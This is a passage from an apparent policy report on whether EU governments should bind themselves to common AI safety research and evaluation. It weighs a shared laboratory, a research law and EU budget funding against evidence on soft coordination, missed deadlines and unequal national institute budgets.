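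- It could train frontier models of its own and study each stage of training, which outside evaluators rarely see. This would be the most expensive design.
- It could train smaller models for research, for instance with a deliberate hidden fault that other teams try to find.
- It could train nothing and study other developers' models. This would cost far less, but the laboratory would depend on those developers for access.

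The closest official project is the European Frontier AI Initiative, which the Commission is setting up with France and Germany. In July 2026 the Commission described it as a collaborative effort to pursue research and innovation bets, attract talent and help found companies. CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* argues that it should be a public-private non-profit, because such a body could try research that profit-seeking companies avoid and would face less pressure to "release or perish". This partly answers the worry that another frontier laboratory would only add a competitor to the race, as long as governments do not create the same pressure by demanding a European champion.

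Cost is the main obstacle. CFG cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. The European Commission estimated that Europe would need to invest hundreds of billions of euros to develop its own frontier capabilities, and acknowledged that public money could cover only part of this. At Dublin, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gave a figure of at least €500 billion for "tech sovereignty" as a whole, The Brussels Times reported.

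So far the EU has chosen to support several smaller efforts. The Commission has given the EUROPA consortium access to public supercomputers to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, and it funds a network of frontier AI laboratories through RAISE. In late November it proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to address the shortage of investment in European technology (StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri de valorificare*). These schemes provide computing power, grants or capital, but do not commit governments to a common laboratory.

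The Commission also has advisers who doubt that Europe should try to lead in frontier models. Jim Hagemann Snabe, its envoy for industrial AI, told the commissioners in September to worry less about winning the race to develop AI and more about putting it to use, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Experts consulted by the AI Office thought Europe should begin by removing market barriers, with computing power and energy as the most urgent priorities for two years. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* records that only some of them recommended selective bets on high-risk research.

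This disagreement affects the case for a European laboratory much more than the case for a common evaluation capacity. If hospitals and power companies use more AI, and most of the best models come from abroad, Europe will need people who can test those models even if it never trains one as good.

### A European Research Area Act

A laboratory would bring some research together in one place, while a European Research Area Act could impose duties on the national programmes that remain outside the laboratory. The Commission announced the Act in 2025, but it is not yet in force. Supporters of the Act argue that voluntary coordination has left European research fragmented. An article in Science|Business argues that EU research money is spread over thousands of poorly aligned projects while member states compete with one another for dominance in AI.

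Under Article 182(5) TFEU, the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments in the Council could pass the Act, so no single country could block it. The Act could require governments to publish their research plans, use common definitions when they report spending, or open some national grants to teams from abroad. A legal definition would have made it harder for the ministry in the earlier example to relabel research on medical software as AI safety.

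Because of Article 4(3), the Act could not easily make France drop a line of research that Germany already funds. An Act covering all of science would also be unlikely to include rules for a field as small as AI safety, so it would be better at exposing gaps and overlaps than at fixing them.

The cost of binding duties would depend on what they required. Common reporting would mainly take up officials' time. A binding version of the EU's old target of spending 3 per cent of GDP on research and development would be far more expensive, since EU countries together spend a little over 2 per cent. Companies account for most of that spending, so a government could break such a law because companies in its country cut their research budgets.

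### The 2028–2034 budget

The long-term budget is more likely than the Act to decide how much common AI research takes place. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a European Competitiveness Fund and related programmes worth €409 billion for 2028 to 2034. That total includes €175 billion for the next Horizon Europe, nearly twice the current programme's budget. In the Action Plan the Commission said it would use the fund to support European AI for cybersecurity, including for defence.

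Governments are still negotiating the budget, which needs the agreement of every member state in the Council and the consent of the European Parliament. Each government can therefore veto it, unlike a research law. The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit* reported that disagreement over competitiveness spending was already delaying the EU's plan for seven AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for training and running models.

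Once member states adopt the EU budget, they have to pay their contributions, and the Commission could use the money to run an evaluation body for several years. This is the simplest way to make cooperation binding because it leaves national research budgets unchanged, but for the same reason it would not align those budgets. A competitiveness fund also does not guarantee money for safety, which would have to compete with chips, data centres and defence.

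The timing is also awkward, because the new budget starts in January 2028 but the Commission wants the evaluation capacity to be working in 2027. The Commission will have to fund the first year from the current budget, and organisations applying to run the capacity may have to hire people before they know how much money it will receive afterwards.

### Objections to a common body

Critics can point out that the British, French and German institutes and the AI Office already assess models, and that ENISA is about to run a testing platform. A further body might repeat their work or, worse, take their staff. If a shared body hired 20 experienced evaluators from a small pool, Germany's new institute could struggle to recruit anyone. Supporters reply that a shared body can borrow staff from national institutes for a year or two and send them back with new skills. They can also argue that it is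 worth paying a second team to confirm results, because the network's joint tests showed that small differences in method can change them.

Delay is a more serious problem, and the gigafactories are a discouraging precedent. In late October 2026, Mitk reported that the body in charge had postponed the deadline for interested consortia for the second time, because governments needed longer to finish their budget procedures and commit money. An evaluation team is much easier to set up than a €30 billion network of computing centres, and the Commission can pay for it without 27 national decisions. An existing institute could also win the call and start with its current staff. Supporters of a large laboratory or a new treaty have no comparable answer to delay, and would probably need the voluntary network to keep testing for years in the meantime.

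The objection to mixing supervision with science goes back to CFG's criticism of the AI Office in 2024. A developer may tell a research institute about an embarrassing fault so that both can study it, but it will be more careful if the institute's staff can also help to fine it. Researchers also want to publish what they find, while a regulator has to protect companies' secrets. The Commission has kept the two roles some distance apart by planning a separate evaluator whose reports pass through the developer. But if the developer also chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator has a commercial reason to please it. The Commission plans to propose criteria for outside evaluators, and steady public funding would make the new body less dependent on its clients.

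Concerns about national control are the hardest to resolve through better design, because a government may not want findings about its own weaknesses to leave the country. Supporters answer that duties can be narrow. Governments could be required to report serious incidents, lend staff and share test methods while keeping the details of any weakness to themselves. This would avoid much duplicated work, but other countries would not receive some of the findings they need most.

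EU duties would not apply to the United Kingdom either, and the Commission seems to accept this. In the Action Plan, it called the UK-coordinated network an important platform for common methods and did not propose replacing it. A separate agreement could include the United Kingdom, as one already does for Horizon Europe, but the EU would have to offer something in return.

Some countries would lose more control than others. Finland, Estonia and Hungary, which asked for common arrangements in 2026, do not appear to have institutes comparable to the British or French ones. They depend on what larger countries and companies choose to tell them, so a legal right to see results would increase their influence. France and Germany would have to share decisions they can now make alone.

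## Whether soft coordination changes what governments do

Binding duties would take some decisions away from national governments, which is hard to justify if voluntary coordination can achieve the same results. Whether it can do so depends partly on what counts as a result. An agreement between governments can change how officials talk about a subject, which policies governments adopt and how they spend money.

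French and German officials might, for example, adopt the same definition of a dangerous AI capability. Their ministries might then each open a grant programme for testing such capabilities. But the programmes would change research only if they paid for work that neither ministry had already planned. A government can adopt the definition without opening a programme, or open one and simply move existing spending into it.

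It is also hard to know what caused a change, because nobody can observe what a government would have done otherwise. Germany decided to set up an institute two years after it endorsed the Seoul Statement. The statement may have helped, but so may the British and French examples, lobbying by German industry and concern about what new models could do.

### What the studies can detect

Research on the open method of coordination mostly examines what officials say and what ministries report. Gornitzka (2005), in *Coordinating policies for a “Europe of knowledge”*, analysed the documents EU bodies produced when they first applied the method to education and research. These documents show which committees met and which indicators they chose, but not whether any national ministry acted differently.

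An expert group interviewed 174 civil servants from the 27 member states and Norway for the European Commission's *The Open Method of Coordination in Research Policy* (2009). Only some had sat on the method's working groups, so the experts could check whether ideas had reached officials outside them. They relied on the officials' own accounts of any effect on policy.

Tamtik (2012), in *Rethinking the Open Method of Coordination*, looked more closely at two of these working groups, one on combining EU research grants with regional development funds and the other on research cooperation outside Europe. Tamtik interviewed 19 national experts from 15 countries and eight Commission staff, and chose to study how they worked together rather than measure policy outcomes.

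*Strengthening a weak policy area through monitoring* (Wroblewski, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of promises with policies. It covers gender equality in research, one of the common actions governments agreed for the European Research Area in 2022–2024. In spring 2024, national authorities in 19 countries reported the objectives they had set and described the measures they were taking.

For AI, the main source is the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). All 27 member states answered the OECD's survey between July and October 2024, and 23 also took part in interviews. National authorities checked the notes on their own countries' policies.

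| Study | Effect on talk | Effect on policies | Effect on spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gornitzka | At EU level only | Not studied | Not studied |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, as officials reported it | Not measured |
| Tamtik | Yes | A few reported examples | Not measured |
| Wroblewski | Stated objectives | Measures that officials could describe | Not measured |
| OECD | Stated priorities | Strategies and programmes | Incomplete figures |

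None of these studies can therefore show that soft coordination changed how governments spent money, though it may have. The only long record of spending against a common target is the statistics on research spending as a share of GDP.

### How officials talk

The open method quickly produced meetings, indicators and reports. By November 2000, eight months after the Lisbon summit, the Commission had presented 15 indicators for comparing national research policies. Gornitzka found that this first round had weak links to national governments, because academic experts did most of the comparison. In 2003 governments gave the task to CREST, a committee of national research officials and Commission staff. CREST's mandate to coordinate national research policies dated from 1974, but it had achieved little.

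Coordination in education was better organised, though governments were not much keener to report. The Commission asked them to report on their actions every year from 2004, but by early 2005 Gornitzka could find only two reports, from Sweden and from Norway, which is not an EU member. Gornitzka thought the method appealed to governments partly because it was vague, so those that wanted closer integration and those that wanted to slow it down could both support it.

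Officials who joined the working groups often valued them. A Commission official told Tamtik that EU research policy had previously involved little more than discussing which subjects the next funding programme should cover. The groups let national experts discuss other questions, such as how to organise cooperation with India. The experts also made useful contacts, and one particularly liked hearing colleagues explain why their programmes had failed.

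The groups probably worked somewhat less well than the evidence suggests. Tamtik invited 42 national experts and interviewed 19, and those who had found the meetings useful may have been more willing to talk about them. Tamtik thought exaggeration unlikely because participation was voluntary and the recommendations were not binding, but these reasons do not rule out bias in who agreed to an interview. One Commission official also suspected that some countries sent people mainly to collect information that would help them limit the EU's agenda elsewhere.

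The new ideas rarely spread far beyond the working groups. The European Commission's expert group found that most officials who had not joined a working group hardly knew the method existed. When interviewers showed all 174 respondents a list of the working groups' reports, no report was familiar to more than 48 of them. The sample was not statistically representative, but it included people who worked in research policy. Participants often had no time to pass on what they had learned, and many ministries kept their EU staff apart from the people who designed national programmes.

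AI safety institutes may have less trouble putting what they learn from other countries into practice. The specialists who attend the international network's meetings often also run the tests, so they can adopt a better method without persuading another department. That may be why the institutes improved their methods from one joint exercise to the next. Grants for interpretability or alignment research mostly come from ministries and research councils, where a gap could easily appear between the staff who handle EU coordination and those who run the funding programmes.

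### Which policies governments adopt

The European Commission's experts graded the method's influence on two five-level scales, one for learning and one for coordination. On the learning scale, the lowest level was no influence from abroad, and the highest was a government adapting another country's entire policy after political debate at home. They placed nearly all the evidence at the middle level, "combined inspiration", where officials took ideas from several countries for one programme or instrument but did not adopt whole policies. On the coordination scale, the method reached only the second level, where governments adjust to one another without having agreed to do so.

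The examples of soft coordination changing what governments do are modest but plausible. One member state used a working group's results in its plan for research cooperation with a country outside the EU. A small member state drew on the discussions when it redesigned its tax incentives for research. An expert whom Tamtik interviewed said the Hungarian government set up a body to coordinate different sources of research money, although this took three or four years.

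Almost none of the 174 officials said that their country had followed a working group's recommendations exactly. The expert group blamed the lack of any procedure for turning recommendations into common targets and national action, and then checking the results. It also noticed that governments paid more attention to topics that were already priorities at home. This makes the examples harder to interpret, because a government that already wants a reform may carry it out with or without advice from its neighbours. Tamtik cites Kröger's study of social policy in France and Germany, where the reforms had begun before the national action plans that the method required.

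#### Commitments without measures

Gender equality in research should have been a fairly easy test of soft coordination, since governments broadly supported the aim. According to Wroblewski, 25 of the 27 EU member states endorsed a joint declaration on it in 2021, and 22 committed to the common action that followed. Only six then included this commitment in a national action plan for the European Research Area. Of the 19 countries that answered a survey, eight had no strategic document on gender equality in research, and 14 gave details of at least one measure.

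Governments had also interpreted the same objective differently. When they promised fair and open research careers, one meant more women in management, another more women professors and a third clearer recruitment procedures. They could all report progress without their policies becoming more alike. A shared objective on AI safety would risk the same problem.

The common indicator did not help much. The EU mainly measures progress by the share of women in the most senior academic posts, which makes Latvia, Romania, Lithuania and Bulgaria top performers, although they rank lower on broader measures of equality. A country can score well because of its history or pay levels, whatever its present government does. Wroblewski therefore wants governments to agree on what they are trying to achieve, and then monitor their policies as well as the outcomes.

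Wroblewski concludes that governments have only partly carried out the open method, because they lacked a real policy debate and meaningful monitoring. The survey represents the older member states better than the newer ones, and it came from an EU-funded project that was helping ministries with gender policy, which may have affected the results. Officials gave more detail on some of the topics for which the project had offered practical support, and Wroblewski suggests that this support may explain the difference. If so, a ministry may need help designing a programme more than it needs another target.

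If ministries regularly agree to objectives and then neglect the monitoring, the method itself has a weakness that a better manual will not fix. Supporters could argue that the method has not had a fair test because governments never fully carried it out, but governments have been free to do so since 2000. Wroblewski partly accepts that the method is at fault, and recommends that governments which volunteer for an action be required to produce a plan and report on it.

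#### National AI strategies

The record on AI looks better at first. By December 2024, 24 of the 27 member states had a national AI strategy, up from five in 2018, and the other three were working on theirs. Most governments told the OECD that they had considered the plan when writing their strategies.

Governments may write a national strategy because they were asked to, but the OECD found that domestic agendas still largely determined the content, and it saw little structured cooperation across borders. Officials valued the plan's general goals but wanted more practical guidance on how to reach them. Many governments revised their strategies in 2023 and 2024, when generative AI had become a widespread political priority, so the plan was not the only reason for the activity.

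The OECD named cloud computing, supercomputers and health data, including genome projects, as exceptions where countries had worked together more closely. In supercomputing, for instance, governments have a shared facility to build and joint money to spend. These exceptions fit the argument for joint funding better than the argument for targets alone, although the countries may have chosen these areas because they already agreed about them.

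### What governments spend

EU leaders wanted research spending to reach 3 per cent of GDP by 2010. According to Gornitzka, it was 1.9 per cent in 2000. The EU missed the deadline but kept the target. Wroblewski notes that spending was still far below 3 per cent when the Commission reviewed the European Research Area in 2020. It is now a little over 2 per cent, so member states have closed less than half the gap after more than twenty years of reports, indicators and annual summits.

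The EU's missed target of spending 3 per cent of GDP on research is the clearest failure of soft coordination of research, but companies are partly responsible. Leaders expected them to provide two-thirds of the money, which left about 1 per cent of GDP for the public sector. Because the target is a share of GDP, a country can also move closer to it in a recession if its GDP falls faster than its research spending.

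Public budgets are a better test of what governments did. Eurostat reported that government allocations to research and development grew by 61 per cent in the ten years to 2024, to €127.1 billion. Inflation and economic growth account for much of that increase. The 2024 allocations were roughly 0.7 per cent of the EU's GDP of about €18 trillion, so governments also fell short of their own part of the target. They might have spent even less without the target, especially after the financial crisis, but these figures can't show whether they would have.

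#### The missing figures on AI

It is not possible to say whether AI investment is on course for the Coordinated Plan's target of €20 billion a year. Only 12 of the 27 member states told the OECD that they had a dedicated budget for their AI strategy. The others funded AI through individual ministries or wider programmes to digitise the economy, so an official would have to go through the projects one by one to find the AI spending.

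EU spending on AI is also hard to track because the budgets of EU programmes do not label it separately. According to the OECD's *Tracking Europe's progress on AI*, the lack of consistent labels makes it hard to monitor progress towards the €20 billion. The figures that governments publish may not be comparable either. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* explains that some are money already spent, while others are budget allocations or political plans for several years. If one minister announces €500 million over five years and another spends €100 million this year, newspapers may report the first as five times larger.

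The OECD and the Commission have therefore tried to estimate total AI investment. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* starts with national accounts and other general statistics, then uses data on patents, university courses and jobs to estimate what share of each type of investment concerns AI. The drawback is that this method can miss most of the effect of a single government decision. In a simplified example with invented figures, a country invests €1 billion in software and the estimated AI share is 5 per cent, so its AI investment in software is put at €50 million. If the government then cancels a €10 million AI project, total software investment falls to €990 million, and the estimate falls by only €0.5 million unless the estimated share also changes.

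An estimate of this kind can show roughly how AI investment is distributed across Europe, but it is a poor way to check whether a particular ministry kept its promise. The Commission plans to use the method in a new AI Observatory. The OECD's review of national policies already serves as a baseline for talks on updating national AI plans, according to the European Commission (2026). Although this baseline arrived seven years late, it is still useful because governments can measure later changes against it.

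The targets have grown much faster than the means of checking them. In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a goal of €200 billion for AI investment. Open Future's *From frameworks to factories* (2026) examined whether anyone could verify such claims. Open Future also described a significant gap in transparency between the announcements and the actual flow of money in *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026), written for the digital rights network EDRi.

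#### Whether anyone counts safety research

The OECD's review does not measure AI safety research. It has no separate category for safety, and the survey does not cover the UK, which has the largest programme. The review groups its findings on research policy into funding programmes, national centres, networks of centres, university institutes, and research on particular themes such as language technology. Governments in 23 countries reported 65 initiatives, 24 for funding and 41 for research centres.

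Some of the listed projects are relevant. The Netherlands has ROBUST, a ten-year, €45 million consortium on trustworthy AI with 54 partners. Austria's FAIR-AI project studies risks such as changes in data and weak human oversight, in preparation for the AI Act. France is spending €73 million over six years on a programme that includes robust distributed systems, alongside the mathematical foundations of AI and models that use fewer resources.

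Adding these amounts would not give a total for safety research. The Dutch project comes to €4.5 million a year, but an unknown share of that would count as safety research under a narrow definition, and the French total covers several subjects. A government could double its work on interpretability or stop it without changing any of the OECD's headline figures. Evidence that the Coordinated Plan has strengthened or neglected safety research therefore has to come from individual projects.

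### Whether governments obey binding law any better

Critics often attribute these failures to the absence of penalties, but many member states also missed a deadline in the AI Act, which is binding. The Act gave each member state until August 2025 to name the national authorities that would supervise it. In November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, 16 of the 27 had not finished. Six had chosen no authority, and ten had made only a provisional choice. More member states had written a voluntary AI strategy than had met this legal duty.

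Naming an authority is harder than writing a strategy. A small team can write a strategy in a few months, and a minister can publish it without new money. To name an authority, a government has to choose the ministry in charge, often pass a national law, and find staff who understand both AI and product regulation. The ten provisional choices suggest that many governments had accepted the duty but had not finished these steps.

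Estonia shows that a government's willingness to act can differ from its capacity to do so. Its ministers have been among the strongest supporters of European action on AI, yet it has been late to set up its own supervision. The delay is hard to explain as opposition to supervising AI, although the government may have considered a national authority less urgent than other business.

The EU's offer to help pay for the planned AI gigafactories has not removed such delays either, because national budget procedures have held up the call. Parliaments usually approve budgets once a year, and a finance ministry that misses the date may have to wait for the next round. Governments with a binding duty to contribute would face the same calendar, unless the money came from the EU budget.

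A law gives a government a stronger reason to act than a voluntary target does, but it does not supply the specialists, parliamentary time or money. Some missed voluntary targets might therefore have been missed under a law too. For example, a small country with no one who can test a model's ability to attack computer networks cannot report the results, whatever the penalty.

Binding law still has two advantages. Its duties are usually specific, so anyone could count how many governments were behind schedule in November 2026, which nobody can do for the €20 billion. They also survive a change of minister, and the Commission can eventually take the country to court. Governments could copy the first advantage in a voluntary agreement by naming an action, a date and a responsible ministry. They could not copy the second, which matters most for commitments a government would rather not keep.

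### Whether coordination can keep up with the models

According to Gornitzka, the first round of comparing national research policies lasted from September 2000 to January 2003. For a question such as how to fund universities, an answer after 28 months is still useful. But leading AI developers release new models every few months, so a finding about what models can do may be out of date before officials agree on its wording.

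| Process | Start | First results | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison of research policies | September 2000 | End of the cycle in January 2003 | 28 months |
| OECD review of national AI policies | July 2024 | Publication in November 2025 | 16 months |
| Alignment Project, first round | July 2025 | End of the first grants, from about August 2026 to early 2028 | 13 to 31 months |
| Illustrative European joint call | Announcement | End of two-year projects, after a year of selection | 36 months |

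The last row assumes that projects last two years and relies on an official's complaint that a call now takes at least a year. Researchers usually publish some results before a grant ends, so some results will usually appear sooner than the figures for both kinds of funding indicate. If a substantially better model appeared every six months, for example, two would appear during a review like the OECD's and about six between the announcement of the joint call and the end of its projects.

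Between the OECD's cut-off date of December 2024 and publication, France launched its AI safety institute and the international network completed two more joint exercises. The OECD made some updates for 2025, but a general survey of 27 countries could not follow such events closely. A government that wanted to know what its neighbours were doing about AI safety would have learned more by asking them directly.

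Shorter cycles could leave too little time for learning. Some officials interviewed for the European Commission in 2009 already thought that yearly cycles were too short for real learning. Participants needed time to understand one another's terms, and ministries needed time to use the advice. An annual review of AI safety programmes could be too infrequent to keep up with new models and still leave governments too little time to respond.

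The delay harms some kinds of work less than others. A three-year project on how to trace a model's internal computations can produce a method that researchers adapt to later models. But if measuring how well one model breaks into networks takes three years, the results will mostly be out of date. Governments could therefore use joint calls and yearly reviews for long-term research and leave urgent measurements to the institutes, provided the institutes return to the pace of their first three joint exercises.

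Binding law is no faster than soft coordination, as the wait for the European Research Area Act and the missed AI Act deadline show. A law could speed up later decisions if it gave an existing body permanent funding and powers, because governments would not need to negotiate again for every new model. This is a stronger argument for a standing capacity to evaluate models than for a legal target for research spending.

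### What would settle the dispute

A good test of whether soft coordination changes what governments do would begin with published budgets. Another survey of officials would not settle the question, because it would again record what they say. Ten governments could agree on a narrow definition of AI safety research, and each could publish its spending for the past year and its plans for the next three. Outside experts would then review each country's programme and recommend one specific change, such as moving €2 million a year to a subject that none of the ten was funding.

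The governments could draw lots to decide which five countries the experts review first, since countries that volunteer for an early review may already be planning reforms. Two years later, anyone could compare the budgets of those five countries with the budgets of the five still waiting. Ten countries are too few for a precise estimate, and a large accident or a sudden advance in AI could change all the budgets at once, but a big difference between the groups would still be evidence that the reviews affected spending.

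If the reviewed governments moved existing money to the missing subject and the others did not, critics would have to accept that soft coordination can change spending. If both groups followed their earlier plans, supporters could claim that it affects how officials talk, and perhaps what they write in their strategies, but not which research governments pay for.

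## What unequal budgets do to voluntary cooperation

A government can take a reviewer's advice to fund a neglected subject only if it has the money and the people. Europe's AI safety programmes differ greatly in the money, staff or computing power they have for the same task. The harm from this funding asymmetry depends on what the partners are trying to achieve together. A rich institute can publish a test that every other country may use for free, but it cannot protect a shared secret that a poorer partner keeps on an insecure computer.

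### The gap in money, staff and computing power

| Body | Money | Status of the figure | Staff | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year (about €75 million) | Budgeted | More than 100 technical staff | Priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing |
| AISI Deutschland | €60 million to at least €75 million a year | Proposed by outside groups | Unknown | Unknown |
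| INESIA, France | Unknown | No figure | Staff of existing bodies, number unknown | Unknown |
| AI Office, EU | €46.5 million to set up the whole office | From 2024; current safety budget unknown | Over 40 in the safety unit | Unknown |
| Finland, Estonia, Hungary | No institute comparable to the British one | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute. CFG reported in 2024 that the government had promised to keep the institute's yearly funding at the 2024/25 level until 2030. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spent the extra money over four years, for example, this would bring its budget to almost £100 million a year.

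The German figures are only requests. Pralle and colleagues found that most proposals aimed for funding similar to the British institute's. Bitkom wants at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, Euro Security reported. The government's launch announcement included neither a budget nor a number of posts, according to Fame Systems. At the end of October the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). In November the Greens proposed turning the institute into a capable, independent testing body, and parliament referred their motion to its committees, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026).

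Spending on AI is hard to identify in the German budget. *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, a 2026 article by the German outlet Netzpolitik, reports that the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found budget lines worth about €800 million in 2026 with a clear link to AI, but could attribute only about €125 million to AI alone. The rest also paid for other things or was not described in enough detail to tell.

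France has a similar problem. In June 2026 the prime minister promised €655 million for AI, but according to Boero's *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* (2026), the sum is not clearly visible in the budget bill for 2027. A more definite amount is the €13.5 million for a research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems at Inria, a member of INESIA, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). Spread over four years, that would come to about €3.4 million a year, less than a twentieth of the British institute's budget. This would understate the French effort, because INESIA's other members also have staff and money.

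Staff numbers are also hard to compare, because the British institute counts only technical staff while the AI Office counts a whole unit. The gap in computing power may matter more, since a long test of an AI agent can require many attempts on expensive machines. The British institute has priority access to national facilities worth £1.5 billion, which are not part of its budget. The American chip company Nvidia is also supporting extra capacity in Britain, partly for testing agents, according to trend's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK*.

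### Sum, largest and smallest effort

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions to a shared good can combine in different ways. Sometimes they add up, sometimes only the largest counts, and sometimes the smallest decides the result. He illustrated the last case with an island where each citizen builds the sea wall along their own land, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch however high the neighbours build theirs.

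Suppose four countries put 60, 30, 5 and 0 units of effort into AI safety. Their total research output depends on the sum, 95. If this effort goes into interpretability projects, a good project in the third country is useful even though the first country has far more projects. The sum overstates their output if two teams unknowingly do the same work.

For a published test method that anyone can reuse, only the largest effort counts, so the result is 60. The British institute has released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source. A small country can use it immediately and would gain little by writing a worse version.

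The security of shared confidential results depends on the country that does least to protect them. Suppose all four countries hold a file of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. An attacker can steal it from the fourth country, which spends nothing on security, so the level of protection is 0 even though the first country guards its copy well.

| Change | Efforts | Sum | Largest | Smallest |
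|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 30, 5, 0 | 95 | 60 | 0 |
| Fourth country receives 5 new units | 60, 30, 5, 5 | 100 | 60 | 5 |
| First country receives 5 new units | 65, 30, 5, 0 | 100 | 65 | 0 |
| First country gives 5 of its own units to the fourth | 55, 30, 5, 5 | 95 | 55 | 5 |

New money for the weakest partner adds as much to total research as new money for the strongest, if both spend it equally well. Funding the weakest partner does not improve the best test method, but it is the only one of the two options that improves security. After that, further gains in security become more expensive because two countries now have an effort of 5 and both must increase it. Raising the smallest effort to 10 takes 10 more units, and raising it to 30 takes 50.

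The group could also improve its security by leaving countries out. Without the fourth country, the smallest effort rises from 0 to 5, and without the third as well, it rises to 30. Institutes that want to exchange secrets therefore have good reason to form small groups, although the countries they leave out may need the findings most.

Real tasks do not fit these cases perfectly. A careful institute with a small budget may guard a file better than a careless one with more money. A published method also needs a second team to check it, and that check depends on the second-largest effort, which is 30 in the example. The need for such checks is a good argument for funding a German institute well, even if it never overtakes the British one.

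### Free-riding

The temptation to free-ride, by waiting for another country to pay, is greatest when only the largest effort counts. The country with an effort of 30 could cut it to 0, and the best method would still be worth 60. The temptation is weakest for shared secrets, because a neighbour's security cannot make up for a country's neglect of its own.

European research spending provides less evidence of free-riding than one might expect. *ERA Communication Synthesis report* (Doussineau, Marinelli and colleagues, 2013) covers the €1.5 billion that European governments spent on coordinated research in 2010, excluding the European Space Agency. Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy paid two-thirds of it, ten others paid 30 per cent, and the rest paid 4 per cent.

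The four large countries also had about 66 per cent of the EU's government research budgets, so they paid roughly in proportion to those budgets. Some countries with small budgets spent a large share on coordination. Bulgaria spent 3.39 per cent of its research budget on it, compared with 1.35 per cent in Germany and 0.13 per cent in Ireland. The figures for Italy and several other countries were estimates based on the EU average, which makes the payments look more proportional than they may have been.

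These figures also show only who paid, so they omit any government that reads its neighbours' results and funds nothing similar. Free-riding on money is difficult in a joint call if each funder pays only its own teams, but free-riding on published findings is much easier.

Germany may have been content to rely on Britain's work during the two years before it decided to set up an institute, or its ministries may just have been slow. Pralle and colleagues warn that until the new institute is ready, Germany will depend substantially on what partners abroad are willing to share. A country that free-rides on others' tests cannot choose which models or dangers those tests cover, which may be why large countries eventually build their own institutes even when they could read the British results for free.

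### Who sets the agenda

A rich partner can choose the subject by starting first, as the British institute did with the Alignment Project. A small funder could accept the institute's priorities or stay away. Threatening to leave would have given it little influence, since the project could continue without it.

Money also has an indirect effect, because it helps an institute hire good researchers and companies may then prefer to work with it. Some AI developers told CFG they had chosen the British institute because it did the best work, though this evidence is anecdotal and dates from 2024. CFG thought differences in funding might affect the institutes' relative influence, but had no outcomes to test this against.

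Singapore's experience suggests that a country doesn't need a large budget to have influence. Its institute grew out of a centre set up in 2022 with a grant of 50 million Singapore dollars (about 37 million US dollars). The institute then ran the network's multilingual tests and led the work on data leakage and fraud. A country may gain more influence by doing work the others need than by having the most money, although 37 million US dollars is more than many small European states could spare.

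The largest spenders in European research programmes all focused clearly on what the EU calls grand challenges, such as climate change and ageing. Doussineau and colleagues described the UK as a leading participant in EU initiatives that closely matched its national programmes. Among the countries that had joined the EU since 2004, they found a similar focus in Poland, the Czech Republic and Estonia, but a weaker one in the rest. This would be consistent with large countries choosing subjects that suited them. It could also mean that large countries agreed with the EU's priorities, or had enough researchers to cover every subject.

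The choice of subject can have consequences for small countries. English and French were the only official EU languages in the network's multilingual exercise, so a Hungarian ministry would have learned little about whether the models' safeguards worked in Hungarian. The EU was taking part, so money alone does not explain the omission, but a Hungarian institute with a few native speakers could have asked for Hungarian to be included and scored the answers.

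### The fixed costs of taking part

Small teams have to attend the same meetings and read the same guidance as large ones. If this work took up two full-time specialists, for example, it would occupy less than 2 per cent of the British institute's technical staff but 40 per cent of a team of five. The small team might reasonably decide not to take part and to run its own tests instead, even if it agreed with all the network's aims.

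Doussineau and colleagues found that the cost and time of preparing and reviewing grant applications vary little with the size of the grant. If an application costs €20,000 in staff time, that is 2 per cent of a €1 million grant but 20 per cent of a €100,000 one. A joint call made up of many small national contributions therefore wastes more on applications and reviews than a call with the same total budget made up of a few large ones.

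Some European research systems are so small that even an ordinary grant competition is hard to run. In 2011 Malta's government budgeted €14.6 million for research in all subjects, about a fifth of what the British AI institute now receives in a year. Prices and budgets have risen since then, but Malta is unlikely to build a broad AI safety programme. Countries with such small research budgets may do better to join one task than to send someone to every working group.

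### Where researchers go

A richer institute can also hire away its partners' best people. Pralle and colleagues report that the British institute pays more competitively than the rest of the civil service. They also cite the payroll company Rise's estimate that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists has risen by 45 per cent since 2023. German law generally stops bodies with federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. SPRIND, the federal agency for high-risk innovation, can make exceptions for compelling reasons, and Bitkom wants a similar arrangement for the AI institute.

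If a researcher moves from the third country in the example to the first, taking one unit of effort with them, the efforts become 61, 30, 4 and 0. Total research stays at 95, or may rise if the researcher gets better computers. The best test method improves slightly. But the total does not show that the third country now has less capacity to check other countries' results or advise its own government.

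National grant rules tend to encourage these moves. Doussineau and colleagues found that in the vast majority of EU countries, foreign researchers could apply for public grants if they belonged to a local institution. Only two member states and one associated country opened their grants to foreigners who lived elsewhere. An Estonian researcher who wanted a Dutch or German grant would usually have had to move or find a local employer. Differences between national career systems made moving harder. This slowed the loss of staff from weaker research systems, but it also kept good researchers from jobs that suited them.

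Governments try to keep their researchers. When Romania cut its budget in 2009, it increased the basic funding of its national research institutes by 30 per cent, largely to retain staff. This may have protected useful skills, though it left less money for competitive grants. The rules and pay gaps explain why an AI safety researcher might leave a small country, but not how many have left.

### The demand for fair returns

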